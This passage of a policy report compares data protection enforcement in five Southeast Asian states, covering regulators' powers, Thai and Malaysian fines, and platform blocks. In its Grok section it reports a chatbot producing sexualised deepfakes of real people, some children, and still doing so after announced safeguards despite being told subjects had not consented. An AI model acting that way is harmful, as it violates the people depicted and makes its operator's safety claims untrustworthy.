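Malaysia's Commissioner has the widest gap between powers and jurisdiction. The Commissioner can search premises with or without a warrant, seize computers, arrest suspects, and order a company to stop processing data. The office can also offer a compound, a payment that settles an offence without prosecution. But the Act covers only commercial transactions and excludes the federal and state governments. If software exposed patients' files, the Commissioner could act against a private clinic but not a Health Ministry hospital.

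A separate law, the Data Sharing Act 2025, covers data that federal agencies share with one another. According to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), agencies must report unauthorised disclosures to the head of the National Digital Department, which is itself part of the government. A leak of data that an agency never shared may fall outside both laws. Malaysia's digital minister has proposed turning the Commissioner's office into an independent commission with stronger powers. That would help regulate private companies, but the commission would still have no authority over ministries unless Parliament also removed the exemption.

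The territorial rule is more promising for AI. Malaysia's Act applies to a foreign company that uses equipment in Malaysia to process personal data, unless the data is only passing through. A foreign firm that runs a chatbot on rented servers in Johor could fall under the Act without a Malaysian office. The data centre operator has to meet only the Act's security requirements because it processes data for others. The rule gives the Commissioner legal authority over the firm renting the servers, but the Commissioner would first have to identify that firm.

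Thailand's Act gives its authority separate legal personality, but the committee that runs it includes the digital ministry's permanent secretary and senior officials from other parts of the government. The security exemption covers public safety, money laundering and cybersecurity, so it probably excludes police databases. The Act covers most other state bodies.

The Philippine Data Privacy Act comes closest to creating an independent regulator. Its National Privacy Commission can open investigations, rule on complaints, award compensation and order a company to stop processing data. The commission tested its independence within a year of its creation, when it found that the Commission on Elections, a constitutional body, had broken the Act by failing to protect millions of voters' records. It recommended prosecuting the election body's chairman, but the Department of Justice decides whether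 to prosecute.

Indonesia's draft regulation falls between the Malaysian and Philippine models. The president would appoint the authority's head, and three deputies would run policy, dispute resolution and enforcement. The ministry would pass on the authority's reports but would not direct its work. The first staff would be the officials who now do this job in the ministry's oversight directorate, so the authority could start at once, but its staff would bring the ministry's habits and loyalties. The authority's independence cannot be judged until it has to decide a case against the ministry.

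### Staff, budgets and workload

No set of official budget and staff figures covers all five regulators. Indonesia has no data protection authority, and the government has not identified a budget line for one, according to PPC Land. Vietnam's work falls to A05, a police department that also handles cybersecurity and high-tech crime, so its total headcount would not show how many officers deal with personal data. Malaysia's office is a government department, and Thailand's authority tends to give totals for advice and fines in its public statements instead of the number of investigators. Anyone assessing these bodies under an AI treaty would have to ask for the figures, with data protection or AI staff counted separately from other employees.

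Workload is easier to examine in the Philippines, although the available numbers are three years old. The National Privacy Commission received 202 complaints for formal proceedings in 2023 and opened three investigations on its own initiative, according to its *2023 Annual Report*. That is a small caseload for so large a country. Thailand's authority received almost the same number of complaints in the year to September 2023.

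Formal complaints are a small share of the privacy concerns that Filipinos raise. The Philippine commission also handled 11,557 concerns raised by email, by telephone or in person, about 57 for every formal complaint. A quick-response project it launched with the ICT department in November 2023 registered 502 concerns in seven weeks, more than twice the year's formal complaints. Filipinos evidently had many concerns to report once reporting became simple. An AI incident system that accepted only formal submissions would probably miss most incidents too.

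The commission also reported a total of more than 670 compliance checks, sweeps of privacy practices, document requests and on-site visits that year. That is fewer than three per working day, a pace officials could keep up, unlike the one implied by Thailand's inspection total. However, the Philippine figure does not distinguish visits from letters. The commission's three investigations on its own initiative are a better measure of how much it finds without help, and that number is low. The report also describes the commission's response to a leak at PhilHealth, the state health insurer, that affected millions of people. The commission built a website where they could check whether their data had been stolen, which was useful to the victims but did not prevent the theft.

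Vietnam's ministry has created a heavy workload for itself. Unless an exception applies, every organisation that sends personal data abroad must file an assessment within 60 days of starting, including companies that use a foreign platform to process data they collected in Vietnam. The ministry must return a result within 15 days. Small enterprises and start-ups are exempt for five years unless they handle sensitive data, offer data processing services or hold data on at least 100,000 people. Even so, tens of thousands of companies could have to file. Reading each assessment carefully in 15 days would take a large staff, and if the staff is small, the ministry is probably checking only that the forms are complete.

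The filings may still be valuable because they show the ministry which foreign services Vietnamese companies use, which an AI regulator would want to know. Companies that offer data processing as a service, including the use of personal data in AI systems, also need a licence, and this requirement may also give it useful information. The other four states' data protection laws do not give regulators such a detailed record of who sends what data abroad.

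### Is a police ministry a better enforcer?

Making the Ministry of Public Security the regulator has advantages for Vietnam. The ministry has investigators, forensic specialists and offices in every province, and companies already know that it can cause them trouble. A commission of lawyers would have to ask the police to find a hidden server or a reseller who ignores a ban. The ministry also existed before Vietnam issued its first decree, while Indonesia is still waiting for an authority to begin work.

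The record so far gives this argument little support. The ministry went three years without a scale of fines, about as long as the Philippines went without a commission. During that time the Vietnam Competition Commission, a civilian agency in the trade ministry, was "very active" in enforcing consumer law, including its privacy provisions, against major companies, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Competition Commission had penalties to use and the police had no scale for theirs. But it does show that the power to impose fines mattered more than having detectives. Decree 330 has now given the police a scale of fines, so the next year or two will be a much better test.

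The main objection is that a police ministry can't check the state, and in Vietnam the ministry is a large part of what needs checking. It runs the national population database and identity app, and since 2025 it has owned MobiFone, one of the country's three big mobile operators. If MobiFone leaked its subscribers' records, the ministry would have to investigate its own company. Viettel, the largest operator, belongs to the Ministry of National Defence, which handles data protection matters within its own purview. The law also lets state agencies process personal data without consent when carrying out their functions, and transfer it abroad without an assessment. Shivhare and colleagues describe enforcement as "heavily intertwined with national security, public order and cybersecurity objectives".

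A 2025 case shows the difficulty. In September the National Credit Information Center, which is part of the central bank, reported a suspected intrusion, and hackers allegedly offered more than 160 million records for sale. Many companies don't report such intrusions. The police ministry is responsible for deciding whether the centre failed to protect the records, which means judging another arm of the same government under penalty rules that predate Decree 330. A published finding against the centre would be good evidence that the arrangement can work.

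Five Indonesians have raised the same objection in a petition to the Constitutional Court over the missing authority, first heard on 25 June 2026. According to the Mahkamah Konstitusi's *Urgensi Pembentukan Lembaga Pelindungan Data Pribadi Diuji ke MK* (2026), they argued that an independent body supervises more objectively and without interference, including when public bodies are involved. They cited Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea, the Philippines and Britain. Singapore is a poor example, since its data protection commission is part of a government agency and its Act does not apply to public agencies. Singapore still has a good reputation for enforcement against companies, which suggests that independence matters much less for policing the private sector than for policing the state.

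Thailand's authority has a government official as vice-chair, yet it imposed a small fine on a state agency in 2025. The Philippine commission is more independent, but it could only recommend that someone else prosecute. Formal independence seems to make action against the state more likely without being necessary for it. A legal exemption for the state matters more, because Malaysia's Commissioner could not fine a ministry even if willing to do so.

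How well a police ministry can enforce AI rules depends largely on who operates the system. It might be the best of the five enforcers at finding smuggled chips in a private warehouse or a banned model on a reseller's server. But it would be the worst placed to report that a police camera system had misidentified people, or that a state-owned data centre was hosting a customer it should have refused. A Vietnamese report of no incidents in state bodies would mean little until the ministry had published at least one case against a state agency or a company it owns.

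## Penalties under the data protection laws

Of the five states, only Thailand is known to have fined one of its own agencies for leaking personal data. The fine was tiny, but it is one of nine whose orders outsiders can check individually. Malaysia's regulator has collected small sums, often over missing paperwork, and the Philippines caps its fines too low to matter much to a large company. Indonesia and Vietnam have punished people who steal data, but neither has reported fining an organisation under its new law for failing to protect data.

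### Thailand's nine fines

Thailand's first fine, of 7 million baht (about $206,000), went to the computer retailer J.I.B. Computer Group, according to GALA's *PDPC Fines Major It Products Retailer THB 7 Million Following Data Breach*. Scammers had obtained customers' names, addresses and contact details and were phoning them, pretending to be company staff. Twenty-three customers complained. IAPP's *First fine imposed under Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act* dates the order to 31 July 2024 and describes three violations. The company held data on more than 100,000 people but had not appointed a data protection officer as required. Employees from nearly the whole organisation could open customers' records. The company also knew about the leak early on but did not report it within the required 72 hours.

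In the first enforcement of Thailand's data protection law, the expert committee fined J.I.B. 7 million baht. This was the most it could impose for the company's breaches, as DLA Piper's *First PDPA enforcement in Thailand* (2024) points out. Thai law sets a separate ceiling for each kind of breach, and the ceilings for J.I.B.'s were 3 million, 3 million and 1 million baht. The highest ceiling, 5 million baht, is for the gravest breaches, such as misusing health data. Greenleaf and Suriyawongkul, in *Maximum fines start enforcement of Thai data privacy law*, call the total the largest fine in any Asian country apart from South Korea and China, but Singapore imposed a larger one in 2019, when it fined a health technology company S$750,000 (about $550,000).

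For a company of that size, though, the maximum fine is modest. Spread over at least 100,000 customers, it comes to no more than 70 baht, or about $2, each. The committee also ordered J.I.B. to improve security, train staff and report within seven days what it had done. Disobeying could cost the company up to 500,000 baht more, a fourteenth of the original fine. A company facing expensive security improvements might save money by disobeying, unless it expected the committee to bring a new case.

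The authority announced eight more orders on 1 August 2025. The amounts in the table come from Tilleke & Gibbins' account, and the per-record figures combine the fines on an organisation and its contractor.

| Organisation | What happened | Fines (baht) | Baht per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agency and its software developer | Hackers sold 200,000 people's data on the dark web | 153,120 each | 1.5 |
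| Private hospital and its disposal contractor | Over 1,000 patient records became snack wrappers | 1,210,000 and 16,940 | about 1,200 |
| Computer retailer | Customers' data reached phone scammers | 7,000,000 | not known |
| Cosmetics company | Customers' data reached phone scammers | 2,500,000 | not known |
| Toy company and its booking-system supplier | An intruder altered about 200,000 records | 500,000 and 3,000,000 | 17.5 |

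The hospital had hired a small family business to destroy old files. The contractor took them home instead, and some ended up as bags for *kanom Tokyo*, a Thai street snack, according to Rajah & Tann's *Press Conference on Fines Imposed on Five Organisations*. The authority found out by chance, from pictures on social media. This is one of the few Thai cases in which it seems to have noticed a breach without a complaint or a report.

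Per record, the hospital and its contractor paid about 800 times as much as the state agency and its developer. Health records are more sensitive, which explains part of the gap. But the agency had weak passwords, no risk assessment and no data processing agreement with its developer, and its fine was only about 5% of the 3-million-baht ceiling for poor security. The computer retailer was fined the full 3 million for the same kind of failing. A fine on a government body mostly moves public money from one account to another, so publicity would probably hurt more than the fine itself, but the published accounts don't name the agency.

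Sources disagree even on the size of that fine. The Thaiger's *Thai hospital fined 1.2 million baht for data breach via snack bags* reports a combined penalty of 153,120 baht for the agency and the developer, while the law firms report that sum for each. The official total supports the law firms' account, because a single payment of 153,120 baht would bring all the fines to 21.38 million baht, less than the "more than 21.5 million" that the minister announced.

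### Did Thailand count one fine twice?

The 2024 fine on J.I.B. and the largest fine of 2025 may be the same fine. Both were for 7 million baht and the same three breaches, and both went to computer retailers whose customers had received scam calls. In October 2025, OneAsia mentioned a 2024 fine on a technology retailer, then listed only five concluded cases "to date", worth just over 14 million baht in total, including a 7 million baht fine on a technology retailer. If that retailer was J.I.B., Thailand has fined organisations in five cases, not six, and the total is 14.5 million baht.

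Adding up the fines can't show whether J.I.B.'s case and the 2025 retailer's are separate, because an official who had counted J.I.B. twice would also have arrived at 21.5 million. The number of complainants is better evidence that they are, since J.I.B.'s case began with 23 and the retailer's had more than 100. MLex's summary of the minister's statement also puts eight orders in 2025 and one in 2024. World Law Group's *PDPC Crackdowns* (2025) and a later DLA Piper note treat the cases as separate too, but they probably rely on the same press conference and so add little evidence.

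The two fines are probably distinct, even though both were 7 million baht. The maximum fines for those three breaches add up to that amount, so any two retailers that committed all three and received the maximum would owe the same sum. The authority could remove the remaining doubt by naming the 2025 retailer. If there was only one fine, the sanction rate would fall from 0.22% to 0.19% of complaints, which makes no practical difference.

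### The sixteen months since

Law firms expected more enforcement to follow the 2025 fines. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *PDPA Fines & Firsts* (September 2025) that "enforcement is now routine", and DLA Piper wrote that the crackdown had begun. Law firms sell compliance advice, so they have some incentive to predict a crackdown. But the authority's total had not changed by June 2026, and no public report of a later fine had appeared by early December.

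OneAsia reported in October 2025 that the authority was investigating Bangchak, an energy company with a large chain of petrol stations, and Thailand Post for exposing millions of customers' records. Neither investigation has produced a reported penalty. Thailand Post is state-owned, so a published decision would show whether the authority will fine a large public body as readily as a small one.

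In June 2026 the head of a Thai software company, who had been following groups that trade personal data on Discord and Telegram, reported a leak covering 36.1 million people, half the population. Post Today reports that the digital ministry asked the authority and the national cybersecurity agency to investigate, and that nobody yet knew which organisation the data had come from. The authority may already have known about the sale, but the public learned of it from a private citizen.

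In August the minister ordered all agencies to check their systems after the discovery of 221 million leaked account records linked to Thailand, or about three for every resident (bangkokbiznews, 2026). Such collections usually mix old leaks with new ones and repeat the same accounts, so the number can't show whether Thai security is getting better or worse. The minister also told government bodies to adopt multi-factor authentication urgently, a year after the authority had fined one of them over weak passwords. Evidently, the rest of the government had not taken this basic precaution after the fine.

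### Malaysia's small sums

A breach of Malaysia's data protection law is a crime, so the Commissioner cannot issue a fine directly. The Commissioner can support a prosecution in court or, with the Public Prosecutor's consent, offer the company a compound, which is a payment that settles the offence. According to Baker McKenzie's *Regulators, Enforcement Priorities and Penalties*, a compound may not exceed half of the maximum fine. Compounds are quick and inexpensive for both sides, but the consent requirement lets prosecutors block even routine settlements.

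In March 2025 the Commissioner published a list of organisations that had paid penalties. Low & Partners' *Types of Offences and Fines Imposed by Data Regulators in Malaysia* groups them by offence. Companies that handled personal data without the required registration certificate paid 10,000 to 20,000 ringgit (about $2,300 to $4,500), or 2% to 4% of the 500,000 ringgit maximum. Some were small firms that had merely forgotten to renew their certificates. Companies that broke one of the Act's data protection principles, for example by collecting too much data or failing to secure it, paid 12,500 to 108,000 ringgit, or 4% to 36% of the maximum at the time.

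Missing certificates are among the easiest breaches to prove, because an official can compare the register with a list of private clinics or hotels and write to those that don't appear. The same skill would help Malaysia run a register of AI providers, if it created one, but not decide whether a registered provider's system was dangerous. Malaysia's record provides much less guidance on cases that difficult.

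Parliament has since increased the maximum penalties for offences against the data protection principles. On 1 April 2025, the maximum fine rose from 300,000 to 1 million ringgit and the maximum prison term from two years to three. A compound can now reach 500,000 ringgit. The March list came out before the change, so it doesn't show how the Commissioner will use the new limits. If the largest penalty on the next list is still around 108,000 ringgit, it will have fallen from 36% of the maximum to 11%, and the amendment will have changed little for the companies that pay.

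The Act gives victims no express right to sue, so they depend heavily on the Commissioner, though they can try to sue on other grounds, such as breach of confidence. Baker McKenzie rated the Commissioner "moderately active" at the end of 2024, which seems fair for an office that carries out inspections and collects penalties, but rarely large ones.

### The Philippine cap

In January 2026 the Philippine National Privacy Commission ordered Metro Retail Stores Group, a listed chain of supermarkets and department stores, to release complete CCTV footage after the company had denied a request for it. It also fined the company 0.75% of its annual gross income, capped at 5 million pesos (about $85,000). *Philippines flags potential record privacy fine in first access-request case* (Galvez, 2026) describes this as the commission's first action over a refused access request and possibly its largest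 fine so far.

The percentage looks serious until one works out where the cap takes over:

5,000,000 ÷ 0.0075 = about 667 million pesos, or some $11 million

Every company with income above 667 million pesos pays the same 5 million pesos for the same offence. Metro Retail probably earns that much within weeks, and a bank or telephone company could be many times larger. These fines can hurt a mid-sized business, but not a global AI provider or the companies that hold the most data. The order to hand over the footage may matter more, since it gives the complainant what they asked for and anyone can check whether the company obeyed.

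Courts can also overturn the commission's decisions. Grace Trimillos borrowed money from an online lender, FCash Global Lending, whose operator went through the contact list on her phone and told her contacts that they were her guarantors and would have to pay her debt. According to SyCipLaw (2026), the commission decided in her favour, but the Court of Appeals reversed the decision because her evidence consisted of unauthenticated screenshots of text messages. On 13 August 2025 the Supreme Court decided the case on a procedural point, holding that the company had waived its objection to the screenshots by not raising it in time.

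That removed the ground on which she lost, but it may not help the next complainant much, because a company with alert lawyers will object on the first day. People who complain about an AI app would often have the same kind of evidence, a few screenshots of what a chatbot told them, and the provider would hold the original logs. A Philippine regulator would therefore need the power to obtain those logs and staff who could tell whether they were complete.

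The commission received 202 formal complaints in 2023, few enough that volume alone should not prevent it from issuing fines. It has had the power to fine only since August 2022, which probably explains in part why fines are scarce. Assessing the backlog would require data on how many cases the commission closes each year and how long the open ones have been pending.

Criminal referrals have had few visible results. The commission recommended prosecuting the elections chairman nearly ten years ago, but this has led to no reported conviction.

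### Punishing the thief in Indonesia and Vietnam

Indonesia has convicted people in data protection cases but has not fined any companies. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners describe three criminal judgments from 2025. One defendant used other people's identity details to open Telegram accounts and sell one-time passwords. A second broke into government systems and sold employees' data on the dark web, and a third used someone's personal data to reactivate a dormant account. In two of the three cases, the data protection law was only an alternative legal basis, and the court relied mainly on Indonesia's older law on electronic information. Prosecutors could probably have won those two cases without the new law.

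In both the Indonesian government break-in and the Thai state agency's case, someone stole government-held data and put it up for sale. Thailand fined the agency and its developer for poor security, while Indonesia convicted the intruder but had no regulator that could fine the agency. A complete system would punish both the intruder and the careless organisation, which otherwise has little reason to improve its security. This matters for AI because many failures will involve a careless operator and no thief.

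Indonesians can also sue, and at least seven civil cases have involved the law. In January 2026 three former contract workers sued in the West Jakarta District Court, alleging among other things that the company had checked their credit history without consent. The courts have not weakened the law, and Indonesia's problem is instead the missing authority. The Constitutional Court rejected all three challenges filed in 2025, which concerned transfers abroad, criminal liability for disclosing data, and the form consent must take.

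Vietnam's police have pursued data traders under the criminal code for years. In 2021 the Ministry of Public Security announced a case against a network that had traded almost 1,300 gigabytes of personal data, but the trade continued. According to VietNamNet, more than 14.5 million Vietnamese accounts were compromised in 2024, and traders dismissed fixed penalties of a few thousand dollars as "operational costs".

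The 2025 law therefore allows fines of up to ten times the illegal profit from selling personal data. Suppose a trader makes 100 million dong (about $3,800) from a stolen customer list and the police catch one trader in ten:

0.1 × 10 × 100 million = 100 million dong

If the police catch one in ten sellers, a fine of ten times the profit gives an expected fine equal to the profit. If they catch fewer, selling is still profitable on average, leaving aside the risk of prison. Multiplying the fine by ten helps only if the ministry finds a reasonable share of the sellers, and nobody has published an estimate of that share.

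By early December, less than four months after Vietnam's new scale of fines took effect, there were no public reports of a fine under it against an organisation that failed to protect data.

### The five records beside Singapore's

| State | Penalties on organisations | Largest known penalty | Share of the legal maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 9 fines in 6 cases, 2024–25 | 7 million baht ($206,000), twice | 100% |
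| Malaysia | Published list of penalised organisations | 108,000 ringgit ($24,000) | 36% of the old maximum |
| Philippines | Fines possible since August 2022 | Up to 5 million pesos ($85,000) | 100%, if the cap applies |
| Indonesia | None; possible from 16 January 2027 | None | None |
| Vietnam | None reported under the 2025 law | None | None |
| Singapore | Published decisions since 2016 | S$750,000 ($550,000) | 75% of the maximum at the time |

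Singapore's largest fine followed a 2018 attack in which hackers took the data of 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, a healthcare group. In January 2019 the data protection commission fined the group's technology supplier S$750,000 and SingHealth S$250,000. The Act covers both because they are government-owned companies, not public agencies. Together the fines came to about 49 US cents per patient. In 2025 the commission fined the casino resort Marina Bay Sands S$315,000 over a leak of about 665,000 loyalty members' data, or roughly 36 US cents per member.

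Thailand compares surprisingly well on this measure. The toy company and its supplier paid about 53 US cents per record, slightly more than in either Singaporean case, but the Thai state agency and its developer paid about 5 cents. Thailand's weakness is therefore its treatment of the state, not the size of its fines on private companies.

Singapore's fines are also small for the size of the firm. Since October 2022 the ceiling for larger companies has been 10% of their turnover in Singapore. Marina Bay Sands had revenue of nearly $4 billion in 2023, the year of the leak, so its fine was less than 0.01% of a year's revenue. With penalties this small, Singapore's reputation probably owes more to the commission's routine of publishing decisions. Since 2016 these have named the company and explained what it did wrong, so a company can look up how the commission treated others in its position.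 The Thai authority, by contrast, has announced its fines in two batches, a year apart.

### Can advice replace fines?

Officials in all five states could object that fines are the wrong measure, because most companies will obey once someone explains the rules. The objection has some merit. The National Privacy Commission cites a survey that found limited understanding of data privacy in the Philippines, especially outside Metro Manila, and feedback that its teaching had been too legalistic. It rebuilt its training programme in response. Penalties can't deter a shopkeeper who has never heard of the law, and a training session costs less than an enforcement case.

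Thailand's authority also uses warnings for simple breaches. OneAsia mentions complaints about companies that kept using former employees' data or kept sending marketing after people withdrew consent. First-time offenders received warnings and corrective orders. A fine would add little if the company stopped the breach at once.

Companies are more likely to follow a regulator's advice when ignoring it leads to a larger fine, as one Thai case shows. The toy company helped its customers promptly and paid 500,000 baht. Its supplier, which was slow to contain the intrusion and did not tell the toy company, paid 3 million. Other companies could reasonably conclude that cooperating would save them a lot of money. The cosmetics case makes this less clear, because Tilleke & Gibbins write that the company helped the affected customers, while OneAsia writes that it offered them nothing. Unless the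 authority publishes its reasons, companies can't tell whether helping customers reduced the fine.

So far there is little evidence that advice alone has changed behaviour. In November 2026 the Thai authority awarded its certification mark to the first 15 organisations. One of them, Thai Credit Bank (2026), reports that it scored above 90% across 128 criteria. But banks already face strict supervision, and organisations that expect to fail don't apply. The mark therefore can't show how advice affected the hundreds of thousands of other organisations that the authority has written to or checked.

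In May 2024 the Philippine National Privacy Commission made an unannounced visit to a shopping mall in Parañaque, Metro Manila, and found 65 shops that had not registered or had committed other violations. It sent them show-cause orders, which require a business to explain why it should not face a penalty, according to Inquirer's *NPC issues show cause orders to 65 tenants of a Parañaque mall*. The commissioner also reminded shops that ignoring the commission's orders could lead to a fine of up to 5 million pesos, according to Manila Bulletin's *Up to P5-M maximum administrative fine for non-compliance with NPC orders* (2024).

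A second visit to the same mall would show whether the notices had worked. If 60 of the 65 shops had fixed their breaches, the commission would have achieved compliance without fines, and its low number of penalties would look like a success. If 40 were still in breach and none had paid a fine, the shops would have learned that they could ignore the next notice.

The cases of Thailand's two computer retailers may show whether fines deter other companies. J.I.B.'s maximum fine made the news in August 2024. If the retailer fined in 2025 had its leak after that, a maximum fine on a competitor had not made it appoint a data protection officer or report a leak. That would suggest that fines deter poorly and that advice deters even less. If the leak came earlier, the case is not evidence about deterrence. The authority knows the date of the leak and could publish it.

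An experiment would provide the best evidence, and Thailand is well placed to run one. Its data protection authority planned in early 2026 to send organisations inspection letters that offer advice. In July it also published detailed rules, effective from mid-September, on people's right to see their own data. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, a company now has 15 days to review a request and normally 30 more to answer it, so anyone can tell whether it has met the deadline.

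The authority could pick 1,000 companies, send letters to 500 of them at random, and hold back the other letters for six months. Volunteers who are customers of the companies would then ask each one for their data. Suppose 40% of the companies without a letter answer properly and 50% of those with one do. The standard error of that difference, meaning the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce, is:

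√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) = about 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

A gap of 10 points is more than three times that, so luck would be unlikely to explain it. If the letters made no difference, the authority could fine some of the companies that ignored them, publish their names, and send the volunteers back to the rest.

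## Blocking and licensing foreign platforms

Most of the fines under the data protection laws fell on local organisations. Against foreign platforms, the five governments have relied instead on blocking services or threatening to, which has worked much faster. In October 2025, Indonesia suspended the registration of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and one day later TikTok handed over data it had earlier withheld. Three months later, Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to act against Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into his social network X, according to Ang's *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI* (2026). The Grok blocks are the closest these states have come to an enforcement record against an AI model.

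### From registration to a network block

Indonesia has the fullest set of tools, and its rules show how one step leads to the next.

1. Registration or licensing. The platform gives the regulator its details and accepts local law. Indonesia's Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 demands this of private online services that operate there, including foreign ones.
2. Takedown orders. The regulator identifies illegal content and sets a deadline for removing it. In Indonesia the deadline is 24 hours, or four hours in urgent cases such as child abuse material.
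3. Suspension. The regulator suspends the platform's registration. The app may keep working, but its owner knows that a block could follow.
4. Blocking. The regulator tells internet providers to stop their customers from reaching the service.

The other states have parts of this system. Malaysia licenses large social media and messaging services. Vietnam requires foreign platforms with at least 100,000 monthly visits from the country to notify the government, and to remove illegal content within 24 hours of an order. Thai officials generally need a court order to block a website. The Philippines has no comparable register of foreign platforms, so its agencies tend to go almost straight to blocking.

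When someone types a web address, their phone asks a name server, usually their internet provider's, where to find the site. The provider can easily block the site by setting that server to return nothing or a warning page. Users can get around this by choosing a foreign name server or a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the site they are visiting from the provider. In September 2024 Malaysia tried to stop people from using foreign name servers by having providers redirect requests meant for Google's and Cloudflare's servers to their own, but it dropped the plan within days after a public outcry. Providers can also discard all traffic to a site's servers, but this risks cutting off other sites that share them.

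On 30 July 2022, Indonesia blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the game store Steam, among others, for missing a registration deadline. Users with money in PayPal accounts complained, so the government temporarily restored access to PayPal, and the main companies soon registered. Registration was little more than paperwork, but the episode showed that Indonesia would block large companies and could get foreign ones to respond.

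### Three blocks on Grok

In early January 2026, people were using Grok to turn ordinary photos of real people, some of them children, into sexual images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so a day later. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January (Trajano 2026, *Grok*) and imposed it the next day.

Indonesia blocked Grok under its 2020 registration rule, as VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI* explains. Regulators initially found that Grok had no effective safeguards to stop users from turning photos of Indonesian residents into pornography, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). They needed no special expertise to find this, because the images were circulating in public.

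Malaysia's procedure is the best documented. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards, according to TechNode Global (2026). Bernama, the Malaysian state news agency, reports that X's replies of 7 and 9 January relied mainly on users reporting bad images. The commission found this inadequate because it did not address the risks in the tool's design. A user can report a fake nude only after someone has made it. The block came eight days after the first notice.

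In the Philippines, the telecommunications regulator blocked Grok within 24 hours of a request from the Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center (CICC), a government body attached to the ICT department. DZRH's *CICC lifts ban on Grok AI after xAI commits to safety reforms* reports that xAI agreed to remove the features that allowed deepfakes and to exclude pornography from the local version. The ICT department lifted the block on 21 January (Digital Policy Alert, *Department of Information and Communications Technology lifted access restriction*) but gave no details of the fixes it had accepted (Technobaboy, *DICT acknowledges xAI’s fixes, Grok set for comeback in Philippines*, 2026).

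Malaysia lifted its block on Grok on 23 January, two days after a meeting with X. The commission's reason was that X "has confirmed" that the safeguards were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The commission did not specify the safeguards, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Indonesia began restoring access on 1 February, based on a letter from X. The letter promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for responding to incidents, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

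Two days later, Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported that, in a test by nine of its journalists, Grok still produced sexualised images after X had announced its curbs, even when the journalists warned that the people shown had not consented. The test shows that X's announcements were poor evidence of what Grok would do. It does not prove that Grok was still producing such images in Jakarta or Manila, because X may have applied different settings in different countries. In March a court in Amsterdam barred the image tools in the Netherlands, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026).

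None of the three governments announced a fine over Grok. Malaysia's commission said in January that it would take X and xAI to court, arguing that they could not disclaim liability where "systemic safeguards have failed", according to The Star's *MCMC to sue X over Grok misuse* (2026). No judgment had been publicly reported by early December.

### TikTok's livestreams

Indonesia's dispute with TikTok was over a request for data. During the nationwide protests of late August 2025, the ministry suspected that accounts linked to online gambling were earning money from livestreams. It asked TikTok for data from 25 to 30 August on traffic, livestreaming and the virtual gifts that viewers send. TikTok supplied some of the data and replied on 23 September that its internal policies governed how it answered such requests. The ministry suspended TikTok's registration on 3 October and lifted the suspension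 the next day, after TikTok sent the missing data.

TikTok has more than 100 million users and a large online shopping business in Indonesia, so the prospect of a block was enough to make it hand over the data, and the app never went offline. The case is encouraging for AI oversight, which would also depend on getting logs from providers. If the same rule covers AI providers, as the Grok block suggests, Indonesia can already demand their logs. But the data Indonesia obtained from TikTok covered six days and a subject that officials had chosen in advance, whereas an AI regulator would often not know which logs to ask for.

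### World's iris scanners

World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, scans people's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb and rewards them with cryptocurrency and a digital identity that proves they are human. Three of the five states acted against World in 2025.

Indonesia suspended World's registration on 4 May, after public complaints. The ministry found that one of World's local companies had not registered, and that the service was using a different company's registration. Tools for Humanity, the firm behind the project, paused its scanning. According to the ministry, the project had collected data from more than 500,000 people in Indonesia since 2021. The registration rule had been fully in force for almost three years, but the problem with World's registration came to light only after the complaints.

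The Philippine National Privacy Commission issued a cease-and-desist order on 23 September 2025 because it found that paying people for scans undermined their consent. In Thailand, the securities regulator and police raided a scanning site in October over suspected unlicensed cryptocurrency trading. In November the data protection authority, which had never fined a global platform, ordered the company to stop scanning and delete the iris data of 1.2 million people. The company paused its service in Thailand too.

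Stopping the scans was much easier than checking the deletion, because local partners run the Orbs in shops where anyone can find them. World has said that it splits the codes derived from irises into encrypted fragments and stores these with separate organisations, some of them universities abroad. To check the deletion, the Thai authority would need to see records on servers outside its jurisdiction, or rely on an auditor or the company's word. An AI regulator that ordered a developer to withdraw a model or delete its training data would face the same difficulty.

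### Telegram in Vietnam

On 21 May 2025, Vietnam's telecoms department told internet providers to block the messaging app Telegram and report back by 2 June. Police had found that 68% of the app's 9,600 Vietnamese channels and groups broke the law through fraud, drug dealing and other offences. Telegram said that it was surprised, that it had answered legal requests on time, and that it had until 27 May to reply to the latest notice.

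Vietnam's order to block Telegram cut off about 6,500 groups that broke the law and some 3,100 that did not, if the police figures are right. As far as public reports show, the order has not led to a settlement like TikTok's. Telegram had less to lose in Vietnam than TikTok had in Indonesia because it has no comparable sales business. The government also had good control of the networks through its state-owned mobile operators. A block is therefore most likely to change a company's conduct where the company earns money. Elsewhere, it only cuts off users who do not install a VPN.

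Regulators enforcing an AI treaty would face some companies with reasons to negotiate, such as a Californian developer with paying customers in Jakarta. Others could evade a block, as an anonymous reseller of a banned model could by opening a new website. If people have already downloaded the model's files, regulators have no service to block.

### Malaysia's licences

Since 1 January 2025, social media and messaging services with at least 8 million users in Malaysia have needed a licence. Operating without one is punishable by a fine of up to 500,000 ringgit (about $110,000), up to five years in prison, or both. TikTok and the Chinese app WeChat had licences at the start. Google questioned whether the rule covered YouTube, and X did not apply, saying it had fewer than 8 million Malaysian users.

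That left the commission checking a user count that X knew far better than it did. From 1 January 2026, the government simplified the process by treating large platforms as licensed whether or not they had applied. This ended the dispute over applications but not the one over how many users X has.

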